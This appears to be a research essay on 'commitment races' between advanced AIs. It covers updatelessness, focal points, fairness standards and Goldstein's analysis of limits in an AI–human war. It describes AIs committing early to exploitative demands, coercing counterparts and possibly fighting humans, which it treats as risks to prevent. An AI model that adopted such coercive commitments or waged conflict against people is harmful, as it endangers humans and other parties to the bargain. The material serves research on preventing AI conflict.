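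She doesn't have to be sure that Bob is such a twin. If her beliefs about what he would do if he isn't one are the same as before, demanding 50 beats demanding 70 once she thinks the chance of a twin is above about 12 per cent. Even if she were certain that every other kind of AI would give in and demand 30, a chance above two in seven would be enough. Two AIs that follow an acausal theory could therefore avoid a clash without being confident that they are alike.

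But the calculation depends on the example's symmetry. If Alice and Bob have different needs or strengths, "do what my twin would do" no longer determines a division, because the twin would be in a different position. And some AIs that are not twins will demand 70, which is still incompatible with a demand of 50.

The similarity between the AIs is also doubtful. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes a decision theory from a decision procedure, which is the whole process by which an agent gets from evidence to a choice. Two AIs may accept the same theory as an ideal and still differ in how they model the problem, which facts about other agents they notice, and how they approximate calculations too large to do exactly. They may also have different evidence when they commit.

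How well a bargaining method works depends on whom one bargains with, so very capable agents may not converge on the same one, even though it is reasonable to expect them to converge on the most effective methods for many other kinds of problem. An AI that dealt mostly with pushovers early on will have learned different habits from one that kept meeting hard bargainers, and both sets of habits may have worked well. DiGiovanni adds that AIs may have to make high-stakes bargains long before they are capable enough for any such convergence to be complete. They can even have an incentive to diverge. If Alice expects Bob to give in to a high demand, she gains by deciding in a way that doesn't mirror his.

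A simpler version of the proposal, without acausal reasoning, is that a rational AI can predict another by imagining itself in the other's place. Pearce objected in 1984, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, that this assumes the other player has only one rational choice. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that there will be several clusters of rational agents, and that similarity will allow accurate predictions only within a cluster. Nobody has measured how large these clusters would be among advanced AIs, and much of the disagreement about commitment races comes from different guesses about their size.

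### What updatelessness solves

Looking was dangerous for Bob because he would act on what he saw. An updateless agent, which keeps to the policy it would have chosen before looking, might be able to look without being coerced.

The standard example is a bet called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money. An ordinary agent would like to commit to paying before the toss, but if it didn't get the chance, it refuses to pay after heads. An updateless agent pays even without an earlier commitment, because it still judges its actions by the odds before the toss.

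Suppose Bob is updateless and learns that Alice has locked in a demand for 70. An ordinary agent would take the remaining 30. Bob instead follows the policy that would have been best before he heard about her demand. If that policy is to insist on 50 whatever she does, he insists on 50. An AI that can foresee this gains nothing by committing early against him. Bob can learn as much as he likes, as long as he doesn't let his demand depend on what he learns.

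DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness could prevent one kind of bad commitment. If an AI locks in a demand only because it never thought of another impartial way to divide things, an open-minded form of updatelessness lets it act as a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. But DiGiovanni considers it a big assumption that the AI can reason this way when the critical moment comes, and another that it can convince others that it does.

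Updatelessness doesn't solve the case where two updateless AIs meet. Each refuses to let its demand depend on the other's, so they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Suppose both start with the beliefs from the opening example and therefore decide to demand 70 whatever they learn. Each can then read the other's code, foresee the collapse, and still demand 70.

Demski (2019), who had long treated updateless decision theory (UDT) as the ideal, came to a similar conclusion in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. A UDT agent does well against agents that adapt to it, because it in effect always moves first. But two UDT agents together are like people who must coordinate by writing down their decisions without seeing each other's. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent tries to choose a policy that covers every contingency,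 which is harder than choosing one action, and tries to do it earlier, with less time to think.

Thinking for longer isn't a safe solution, because thinking about the other side is itself a kind of updating. But an AI that stops thinking early commits to a policy based on poor beliefs, and the best available theory of reasoning under limited computation guarantees almost nothing about how good early beliefs are. So an AI has to choose how much its demand should depend on what it learns. More dependence makes a clash less likely but exploitation of the AI more likely. The right balance depends on the AI's initial beliefs, and nothing ensures that two AIs start with the same ones.

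People who deal with the same world for a long time come to share many beliefs. Demski argues that this agreement comes from learning, which an agent sets aside when it goes back to its starting assumptions. He still thinks it wise for agents to be updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin lands, but he suspects that they have to learn from something like experience of each other in order to coordinate.

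### The case for expecting capable AIs to manage

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued in a reply to *The Commitment Races problem* that these races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. A sensible agent, he said, makes sure that nobody gains by committing against it. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice considers 50 each fair, but Bob demands 70, so she accepts with a probability slightly below five in seven. Bob then averages slightly less than the 50 he could have had by asking for it. Alice averages about 21, when she could have had 30 by always accepting, but her policy gives Bob no reason to demand 70 in the first place. Committing earlier doesn't help him, because she is just as likely to refuse the demand whenever he made it.

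The proposal also has a precedent. Programs that can read each other's code can each cooperate on condition that the other does too, even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where theorists used to think that rational players had to betray each other. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to suspect that bargaining has a solution too.

DiGiovanni thinks the precedent doesn't carry over. The prisoners already agree on the outcome they want, and greater ability can help them hold each other to it. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is the other agent, whose abilities may be growing too. (A chess program that improves will beat more people, but it gets no better results against a copy of itself.)

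The policy of refusing unfair demands removes Bob's incentive to make one only if he chooses his demand in response to the policy. Alice doesn't choose her policy in response to his, because she doesn't want to be exploited, so she can't be confident that he will choose his in response to hers. He may reason that many agents will accept a demand of 70 as long as it is unconditional, and commit to it without looking at her policy. Her policy then doesn't deter him, and the deal fails a little more than two times in seven. To rule this out, practically all AIs in such bargains would have to adopt the same policy, and the earlier doubts about convergence apply here too.

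Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that the AGIs people actually build would be among them. Under most accounts of rationality that experts would recommend today, an agent should make the best reply to whatever it faces, and a bully can exploit that.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes the idea that AIs are in a hurry. On this view, an AI has only two deadlines. It must commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before its own deliberation becomes so vast that the other side can no longer work out the result. Neither deadline is urgent for a superintelligence, which can think for as long as it needs about what is fair while deliberately not simulating its counterpart, then commit, and then look at what the other side has committed to.

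Because the two commitments may still overlap slightly, the post adds a graded punishment. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent of a pie, each ends up with 47, which is a tolerable loss for a small mistake. But the loss rises steeply with larger demands. Each side would keep 35 per cent if both demanded 55, and nothing if both demanded 70. The scheme therefore helps AIs that already nearly agree, but not Alice and Bob.

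The author then found a flaw involving exceptions. Suppose Alice adds a rule that she will yield to an opponent that made itself immovable before it could have known about this rule. By the post's own logic, the rule saves her from pointless fights and can't encourage anyone to become immovable, since it excludes those who were counting on it. But if capable AIs all add such a rule, becoming immovable while ignorant of it is a winning strategy after all, and the race may start again. The author had also come to doubt that an AI could think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining its counterpart well enough to be influenced by it.

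Another hope is that AIs will learn what to expect from each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives this formal support. Roughly, if players repeat a game indefinitely, make the best reply to their beliefs, and did not rule out in advance what actually happens, they eventually predict each other well and approximately play an equilibrium of the repeated game. Advanced AIs will presumably have long records of past behaviour to learn from.

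DiGiovanni replies that Alice's decision depends on her beliefs about Bob's program in this particular bargain, and that Bob's record doesn't settle them. Bob based his earlier choices on what he believed about others at the time, and he has since revised those beliefs. The stakes may have been lower, and there may have been an authority to enforce the rules. It is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from such cases to a single, irreversible bargain. The usual arguments for equilibrium also leave out her incentive, described above, not to learn too much before she commits. And reaching an equilibrium isn't always good. Demski points out that repetition opens up many ways to cooperate but also adds a great many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone.

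These replies show only that intelligence doesn't guarantee peace, not that clever AIs will probably fight. DiGiovanni himself thinks smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Hawkish demands are generally riskier than fair ones, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical fairness. He objects to how confidently others reach the same conclusion. An AI with values very unlike ours might not mind conflict much, or might be very sure that its opponents will give in, and so could find a hawkish demand worth the risk.

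One commenter on DiGiovanni's 2023 post asked why people shouldn't leave all of this to the AIs, which ought to be good at decision theory and will know far more about their situation. DiGiovanni agreed that some of it can safely be left to them. But an AI can be excellent at problems it faces alone, and at problems where everyone wants the same outcome, without any practice at bargaining with others who want different outcomes. Its developers might also have given it a bad commitment before it could judge for itself, for example by training it to insist on a fair share with no other safeguard. And some cooperative commitments may take time to make credible, so an AI may work out what it should have promised too late for anyone to believe it.

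## Can a focal point make the demands of two AIs compatible?

Alice and Bob's demands clash because each AI expects the other to give way. If both expected the same split, each would do best to demand its share of it. They might come to expect that split just because it stands out. An outcome that people or machines expect each other to choose for this reason is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked his students where and when they would wait for a stranger in New York if the two couldn't arrange a meeting. According to the American Economic Association, many said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon.

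### What makes an outcome stand out

The station works because each stranger expects the other to think of it, and expects the other to expect the same of him, even if it is no better a place to wait than any other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that most situations contain some clue of this sort. It may come from symmetry, precedent, analogy or accident, and any clue will do if both sides recognise it as the clue.

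A good clue has to be both prominent and unique. A couple who lose each other in a department store can meet at the lost-and-found desk, unless the store has several. In one of Schelling's experiments, people had to choose the same spot on a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Prominence also depends on who is looking. Ordinary people might walk to the centre of a round plain to meet, but on an irregular plain only a mathematician would expect to meet anyone at the centre of gravity.

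Schelling thought focal points work even when people disagree about which outcome is best. Suppose two parachutists who dislike walking have landed in different places and can't communicate. If their map shows one obvious meeting place, the parachutist who landed farther away has to do most of the walking. He may think this unfair, but he can't propose anything else, and if he goes anywhere else he will be there alone.

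Schelling tried out a game with the same rules as Alice and Bob's, except that players could claim any part of $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another game, two players had to name the same side of a coin. If both said heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2, and if both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Heads is the more conventional choice, and 16 of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players chose it, even though it paid B less. Pairs drawn at random from these players would match about 58 per cent of the time. They would never match if each player held out for $3, so the convention of choosing heads helped, but much less than the equal split did in the $100 game.

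### How a salient split changes Alice's demand

In the opening example, Alice's probabilities for Bob's demands of 30, 50 and 70 were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so she demanded 70. Suppose instead that the equal split stands out and her probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Demanding 70 is now worth 0.2 × 70 = 14 units on average, demanding 50 is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, and demanding 30 is still worth 30, so she demands 50. If Bob has the same beliefs about her, he also demands 50, and each gets 50.

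More generally, let p, q and r be the probabilities that Bob demands 30, 50 and 70. Demanding 30 is then worth 30 to Alice, demanding 50 is worth 50(p + q), and demanding 70 is worth 70p. Demanding 50 is better than demanding 70 if 50(p + q) > 70p, which simplifies to q > 0.4p. It is better than demanding 30 if 50(p + q) > 30, so p + q must be above 0.6. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this means r must be below 0.4.

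Alice's original beliefs meet the second condition but narrowly miss the first. If she keeps the probability that Bob demands 70 at 0.3 and shifts some probability from him demanding 30 to him demanding 50, she switches to demanding 50 once q rises above 0.2. That takes a shift of slightly more than 0.1, so she can switch even if the equal split isn't Bob's most likely demand.

The second condition can be harder to meet. If at least 40 per cent of those AIs insist on 70, demanding 50 is no longer Alice's uniquely best choice, however the others divide between 30 and 50. So a focal point has to reduce the number of AIs that make high demands, and also attract those that would otherwise give way.

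Beliefs built around a focal point also hold up under further thought. With her original beliefs, Alice would have found that she was wrong about Bob if she had worked through his reasoning. If both instead start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, working through his reasoning shows her that he will demand 50, which she already thought was his most likely demand.

The same mechanism can support an unequal split. If 70 for Alice and 30 for Bob stood out, and Bob thought the chance that Alice would demand 70 was greater than four in seven, he would do best to demand 30, whatever else he believed. Schelling insisted that focal points are often not fair. He considered even the equal split somewhat arbitrary, because people choose it for its mathematical simplicity, and it looks fair only when they know nothing about need or ownership.

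### What happens when people want different outcomes

People are good at matching when they don't care which option they match on. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) recount that 36 of Schelling's 42 participants (86 per cent) chose heads when heads and tails paid the same. The share was 70 per cent in the version with unequal prizes.

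In 1994, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden introduced a method for studying how people find such matches. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) also uses it. Participants first pick whichever item they like from a set, then earn money if they correctly guess what a partner picked. An item that many people pick for its own sake has primary salience, and one that many expect others to pick has secondary salience. Researchers can then compare these picks and guesses with what people choose when trying to match. If the choices differ from the guesses, people are doing more than predicting each other's tastes.

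In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested how well a focal point helps people coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. Students in Chicago chose between the famous Sears Tower and the lesser-known AT&T Building. When a match at either building was worth $100 to each player, 90 per cent of 60 students chose the Sears Tower, so random pairs would have matched 82 per cent of the time. In another version, a match at one building was worth $101 to the first player and $100 to the second, and a match at the other building reversed these amounts. Only 60 per cent of 99 students then chose the Sears Tower, which implies a matching rate of about 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

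The students only imagined playing this game (see the instructions in Crawford and colleagues' *Web Appendix*), so the extra dollar might matter less in practice. But Crawford and colleagues found similar failures in games with options labelled X and Y. Players tended to match on X when payoffs were equal, but even a slight conflict of interest made the labels almost useless. Greed caused some of these failures, but when the difference in payoffs was small, players tended to choose the option that favoured the other player, which also prevents a match if both do it.

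Crawford and colleagues explain this by supposing that people think only a few steps ahead. The simplest player looks at the payoffs and uses a label to decide only if the payoffs are equal. A player who thinks one step further makes the best reply to the simplest one, and so on. Once the payoffs differ, even by a dollar, nobody uses the label in their reasoning.

This may be too pessimistic about bargaining, where people claim things for themselves instead of trying to name the same option. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) tested pairs of players on a grid that showed a base for each player and several discs worth money. Each player claimed discs without knowing the other's claims. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. Otherwise, each kept the discs they had claimed. In some of the 24 scenarios, some discs lay closer to one player's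 base and some to the other's. In the matching control scenarios, all the discs were equally far from both bases. A disc's distance from the bases did not affect its value.

Players still tended to claim the discs on their own side, and they lost less money to clashes and unclaimed discs than in the control scenarios. The effect was clearly weaker when the best available split was £5 and £6 than when both players could have £5, but it didn't disappear. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) later replicated these findings and traced the weaker effect mainly to the conflict of interest, not to the inequality itself.

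Hiding a conflict of interest from people doesn't necessarily make them rely more on a clue. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017), players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves matched no better than players who could see the conflict, and possibly worse, because they couldn't ignore their own payoffs. Players did better when nobody knew the exact values, but still not as well as when there was no conflict. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes improved matching when the payoffs were symmetric but made no difference when they weren't. So having a lot to lose is not much reason to expect two AIs to find the same split.

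But most of this evidence comes from games where players with conflicting interests could not choose an equal split, and Alice and Bob can. Isoni and colleagues describe two games by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which players could match on an outcome that paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, or on one that paid the reverse. In one game, a third option paid 9 to each, and 69 per cent of players chose it, although it paid slightly less in total. In the other, the third option paid 9 and 8, and only 5.6 per cent chose it. Equality also matters when people can talk. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), players who negotiated up to a deadline strongly tended to agree on efficient splits that were as equal as possible.

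The experiments are fairly encouraging if both AIs regard 50 units each as the equal split, but much less so if the AIs have different needs and each would call a different division equal.

How the AIs reason also matters. Schelling rejected explanations that start from a naive player, and theorists have since developed his view into an account called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and then does its own part. To distinguish team reasoning from choosing the best reply to a partner's expected move, Isoni and colleagues changed the rules of the disc game in their 2025 experiment. Each of 100 participants earned the value of every disc that they claimed and their partner didn't. Claiming every disc could therefore never earn a player less than claiming only some, but if both players claimed every disc, both earned nothing.

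A player who only wanted the best reply would claim everything. Between 35 and 63 per cent of players did so, depending on the game, and they were a majority in only four of the 24 games. Most of the others claimed a share in one of the most equal efficient splits. This is good evidence that many people look for a joint solution, but in every game at least a third of players did not. An AI trained to find the best reply might behave more like the players who claimed everything.

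### Would both AIs see the same focal point?

Facts about the two sides can easily move a focal point. Schelling asked players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating. If their offers fell short of the total, each would pay the full $25. This is the $100 game in a different form, but 12 of 16 players chose $10 for the poorer and $15 for the richer, in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players chose to split the bill equally. He concluded that the added details had obscured the subtler cue, proportion to income, and left only the cruder one, equality.

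Two AIs that know a lot about each other may also have too many possible focal points. Alice might notice that both have equal rights to the computing power, while Bob might notice that he has twice as many users to serve. Either fact could support a focal point on its own. An AI could also exploit this. Schelling noted that much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the problem so that the obvious answer is favourable, and that a party who fails at this can still add enough noise to hide the answer it dislikes.

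Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that rival focal points can keep people from using a clue they can see. They paid students $5 for choosing the same name as a partner from three names on shuffled cards. When the names were two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 per cent chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two presidents. Yet when a separate group of students had to find the odd one out in the second list, 80 per cent picked Tianjin. The two best-known formal standards of fairness could likewise act as rival focal points for AIs.

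Different groups may also look for different kinds of clue. Gneezy and Rottenstreich report earlier experiments by Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden in which Dutch players saw the German city of Mannheim listed with four capitals. Only 17 per cent guessed that a partner would pick Mannheim for its own sake, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match, apparently because it was the odd one out. English players saw Calais listed with four capitals, and 61 per cent chose Paris, the most prominent. Players in each group matched each other fairly well. But a Dutch player and an English player who followed these habits on the same list would tend to choose different cities.

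In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges worries that AIs built by separate developers could differ in a similar way. Training usually rewards an AI for reaching agreement with its training partners, so it may learn conventions that an AI trained elsewhere doesn't share. Torges compares this to human upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students, but from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. In most studies where people from different cultures played each other, they also cooperated less than people from the same culture did, though Torges considers this weak evidence because people may simply distrust strangers.

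AIs trained on largely the same human writing may agree more about what stands out than these comparisons suggest. Experiments can test this for current language models.

A third party can also create a focal point where there is none. In another of Schelling's games, one person had found $16 that another had lost, and the two had to write down compatible claims. A mediator suggested to both that the owner take $11 and the finder $5, and all 15 players followed the suggestion. Each knew the other had heard this split and no other, so they could coordinate on it even though the mediator couldn't enforce it and even if they didn't think it especially fair. Two AIs could use a published recommendation in the same way if there was only one and each knew the other had it.

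### When the other AI has already committed

A focal point works by changing what agents expect, so it can't influence an agent that no longer acts on its expectations. If Bob has already locked in a demand of 70 out of 100, the prominence of the equal split won't change his demand. The focal point can even do harm, because if Alice doesn't know about his commitment, it leads her to demand 50 and they fail to reach a deal.

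In one version of Schelling's map game, player A knew where B was, B didn't know where A was, and both knew this. Nearly all the A players walked the whole way to B, and most of the B players stayed where they were. Schelling wrote that a radio that can send but can't receive gives a player an even stronger position. A parachutist who announces that he will wait where he is, and that he can't hear any reply, leaves his partner no choice but to come to him.

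To prevent a clash, the focal point has to influence Bob before he commits. He may still think that he can override it. Suppose he is sure that Alice will give him whatever he has committed to if she learns of his commitment, and will demand 50 otherwise. Committing to 50 gets him 50 for certain. Committing to 70 gets him 70 if she learns of it in time and nothing if she doesn't, so it has the higher expected value if he thinks the chance that she will learn is above five in seven, or about 71 per cent. Even an equal split that everybody recognises therefore does not end the race to commit first if commitments are easy enough to see. If Alice makes the same calculation, both commit to 70 and their demands are incompatible.

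Torges is more hopeful about a single early commitment, because the second party then has nothing to gain by refusing to match the first. But this helps only if one side is clearly ahead and the other learns of the commitment in time.

A focal point could still help Alice resist. Bob's gamble turns out equally badly whether she never learns of his demand or learns of it and rejects it, so she deters him if the combined chance is more than two in seven. (Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands has the same threshold, because it also compares 70 with a sure 50.) But Bob has to believe that she would refuse, and that she has a definite point below which she won't go.

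Schelling's account of ordinary negotiation suggests why a focal point could serve as that limit. Most bargainers would accept somewhat less than they ask for, and the other side knows it, so they need a reason to stop conceding at one point rather than slightly further on. A negotiator who lowers his demand from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but if he lowers it to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Negotiators need a shared stopping place even when they can talk. According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, Schelling argued that talks with a fixed deadline always end in a final moment when each side must choose without hearing the other, so both can expect whatever stands out at that moment to shape the earlier talks too.

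### Focal points that keep a conflict from growing

If the two sides' demands clash and a fight follows, they may still tacitly agree on how far it should go. Schelling's examples are from war. Neither side used poison gas in the Second World War, and the Korean War stayed within Korea and didn't become nuclear. He thought such limits had to differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree. Each side can guess that the other has "no gas" in mind, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and enemies who can't talk are unlikely to settle those questions the same way. A river or a coastline can mark a stable front for the same reason. Schelling admitted that his theory was more useful for finding such limits than for predicting how likely armies are to keep to them.

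Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, fears that a war between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power would lack these limits. He models the choice between limited and total war as a simple game. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without restraint, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. A limit that both sides recognise can make them that confident.

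Many of the limits people rely on are symmetrical. An army that spares the enemy's cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own, and it can answer in kind if the enemy doesn't. This strategy of treating others as they have treated you, called tit for tat, requires some idea of what counts as the same treatment. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. The distinction between conventional, biological and nuclear weapons might also matter little for software that runs in many places at once. Data centres may be in human cities, so humans couldn't attack the AIs without killing their own civilians.

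Goldstein's argument is about AIs fighting humans, and it seems weaker for two AIs fighting each other. Alice and Bob would both depend on data centres and electricity, so "no attacks on data centres" would protect something they both need. Humans depend on them too, so even a war between humans and AIs might have more possible limits than Goldstein's list suggests. But neither side would have a history of keeping to these limits, and it is unclear whether a rule that nobody has ever followed can stand out enough to serve as a focal point.

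Goldstein proposes several ways to create some of the missing symmetry, all of which would have to be in place before a war began. Developers could separate civilian AIs from military ones. Humans could give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war might be about its borders. Governments could also publish "price lists", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, which would match each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. Some of these measures carry risks. A territory, for example, could give hostile AIs a base. A price list would also require both sides to accept that a particular cluster is worth a particular city, and they could disagree about that as easily as Alice and Bob disagree about 100 units.

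## Which standard of fairness could AIs share, and what if they hold different ones?

If Alice and Bob differ in their needs or abilities, an even split is no longer clearly fair. They could instead use a formal rule, such as the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the two that Kokotajlo's AGIs disagreed over. These rules can produce different splits even in simple cases.

### One data centre, two fair divisions

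Suppose Alice and Bob share a data centre with 100 machines. Each machine is worth one point to Bob, who can use all 100, and two points to Alice, who can use only 50. Points measure utility, or how much an AI values an outcome. If Alice gets *a* points, she is using *a*/2 machines, so Bob gets 100 − *a*/2 points from the rest. If they fail to agree, both get 0. Economists call this outcome the disagreement point.

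Nash's solution, from 1950, is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Writing u for what each side gets and d for its disagreement payoff, the product is

(u for Alice − d for Alice) × (u for Bob − d for Bob).

Here that is a × (100 − a/2), which is highest when a is 100. Alice then gets 100 points and Bob gets 50, and each gets 50 machines.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, from 1975, compares each side's gain with the largest gain it could have made. It picks the efficient division at which both sides get the same fraction of their maximum. If m is the most a side could get, the condition is

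(u − d) / (m − d) for Alice = (u − d) / (m − d) for Bob.

Each could get at most 100 points, so the condition becomes a = 100 − a/2. Alice gets a third of the machines and Bob gets two thirds, which gives each of them about 66.7 points. If Alice insists on 100 points, she leaves Bob at most 50. He insists on 66.7, so both end up with nothing.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the axioms that each solution satisfies. Both solutions are efficient, and both are impartial, meaning that swapping the two sides' names makes no difference. Neither depends on the units used to measure each side's utility. They differ on how the answer should respond when the available options change.

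| Situation | Nash (Alice, Bob) | Kalai-Smorodinsky (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can use all 100 machines | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| Alice can use only 50 machines | 100, 50 | 66.7, 66.7 |
| The same, but Bob works badly with few machines | 66.7, 66.7 | 66.7, 66.7 |

Nash's solution satisfies an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that removing options nobody chose should not change the answer. If Alice could use every machine, both solutions would give her 50. Suppose she then learns she can use no more than 50. Nash's solution still gives her 50, because the new limit only rules out options that weren't chosen. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, she loses a third of her machines because her maximum has halved.

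Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with one about improvements, called monotonicity. In the table's last row, Bob loses one point for each of the first 33⅓ machines he gives up, but four points for each one after that. Suppose he fixes this weakness. He can now do at least as well as before however many machines Alice takes, yet Nash's solution cuts his share from 66.7 points to 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution rules this out as long as Alice's maximum stays the same. (Stastny and colleagues state the axiom more broadly, as if no improvement could ever hurt anyone, which is more than the solution guarantees.)

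Alice can argue that options she was never going to get shouldn't count against her, and Bob can argue that becoming more capable shouldn't leave him worse off. Both principles sound reasonable, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the other.

Other standards compare the two sides' points directly. The utilitarian standard maximises the total points, which here gives Nash's split. The egalitarian standard maximises what the worse-off side gets, which here gives Kalai and Smorodinsky's split. But if we counted each of Alice's points as half a point, the egalitarian standard would give her 50 machines instead of a third of all the machines. Two AIs with very different goals may have no agreed way to convert one side's points into the other's.

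Standards of fairness do exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues imagine a choice between two outcomes, one worth 15 to the first player and 10 to the second, and the other worth 1 to the first and 11 to the second. No impartial standard would favour the latter outcome, so a player who demanded it couldn't claim to be following a different idea of fairness.

### Agents trained on different standards

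Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, have different standards of fairness. In one game, two players repeatedly chose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Choosing Bach together gave one player a reward of 4 and the other 1, choosing Stravinsky together gave each player 2, and choosing different concerts gave them nothing. The utilitarian standard favours Bach, and the egalitarian one favours Stravinsky.

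In the other bargaining game, players moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to collect some coins together, and these shared coins benefited one player more than the other. Each player could also collect coins of its own colour by itself. Taking only the shared coins maximised the players' total payoff, but a standard that penalises inequality would let the player who gained less from them sometimes take a coin of its own. For comparison, the researchers used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate.

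The researchers trained agents in pairs, then compared how well they did with their training partners and with agents from other pairs. They gave some agents an explicit standard. These agents learned one policy that served the standard and another that punished a partner by minimising its reward, and they switched to the second when they detected cheating. Other agents had no explicit standard and used LOLA, a method that accounts for how one agent's learning influences the other's.

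In the two comparison games, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if they didn't. LOLA agents playing the concert game settled on different efficient outcomes in different training runs, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Developers can therefore end up with incompatible AIs without choosing a standard.

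In the coin game, agents with different standards sometimes cooperated very poorly. Each pair received a score from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result by at least one of the standards. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. When the first player was utilitarian and the second was inequality-averse, the score was 0.12. With the standards swapped, it was 0.92, probably because each player then followed the standard that favoured the other. The low score arose partly because agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

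The researchers then made some agents flexible by giving them both standards. A flexible agent first checked whether its partner was following the other standard. If so, it chose again at random between the two. It punished only behaviour that fit neither standard. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of any partner that accepts only one, so each side has a reason to be inflexible.

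Stastny and colleagues also proved that if two agents each follow their part of a different fair equilibrium, neither can get more than the smaller of the two amounts that the two standards would give it. In the data centre example, Alice can get at most 66.7 points and Bob at most 50. A policy that does better than this against agents with other standards cannot be part of an equilibrium, so others can exploit it.

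These were tiny networks in 2021 with perfect information about each other's rewards, and today's language models learn their habits differently. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026) describes three patterns in how such models play the ultimatum game. Some play to maximise their own payoff, keeping as much as possible when they propose and accepting tiny offers when they respond. Some act like human players and reject low offers. Others give away well over half. So language models don't all learn the same standard of fairness by default.

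Even a model that faithfully copied people would have to copy particular people, and standards of fairness differ between groups. In ultimatum games described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent, while the other group studied was more willing to accept low offers. Recent research has also looked for remedies that need no shared standard, such as those in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton.

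### Refusing unfair offers just often enough

An AI could keep its own standard of fairness and still make some deals with AIs that hold another, for example by following Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing demands it considers unfair. If Alice thinks an even split of 100 units is fair and Bob claims 60, she accepts with a probability just below 5/6. Bob then gets slightly less than 50 on average, and Alice gets about 33.3.

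She could deter him just as well by refusing every claim above 50, but then she would get nothing whenever he made one. She could also accept with a probability equal to the share she is offered, here 40 per cent. An even split would still be Bob's best offer, but many more deals would fail. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts as often as she can without letting Bob gain from an unfair claim. People do something loosely similar. According to his page *Ultimatum Game*, they almost always accept an even split and reject lower offers more often the further they fall below it.

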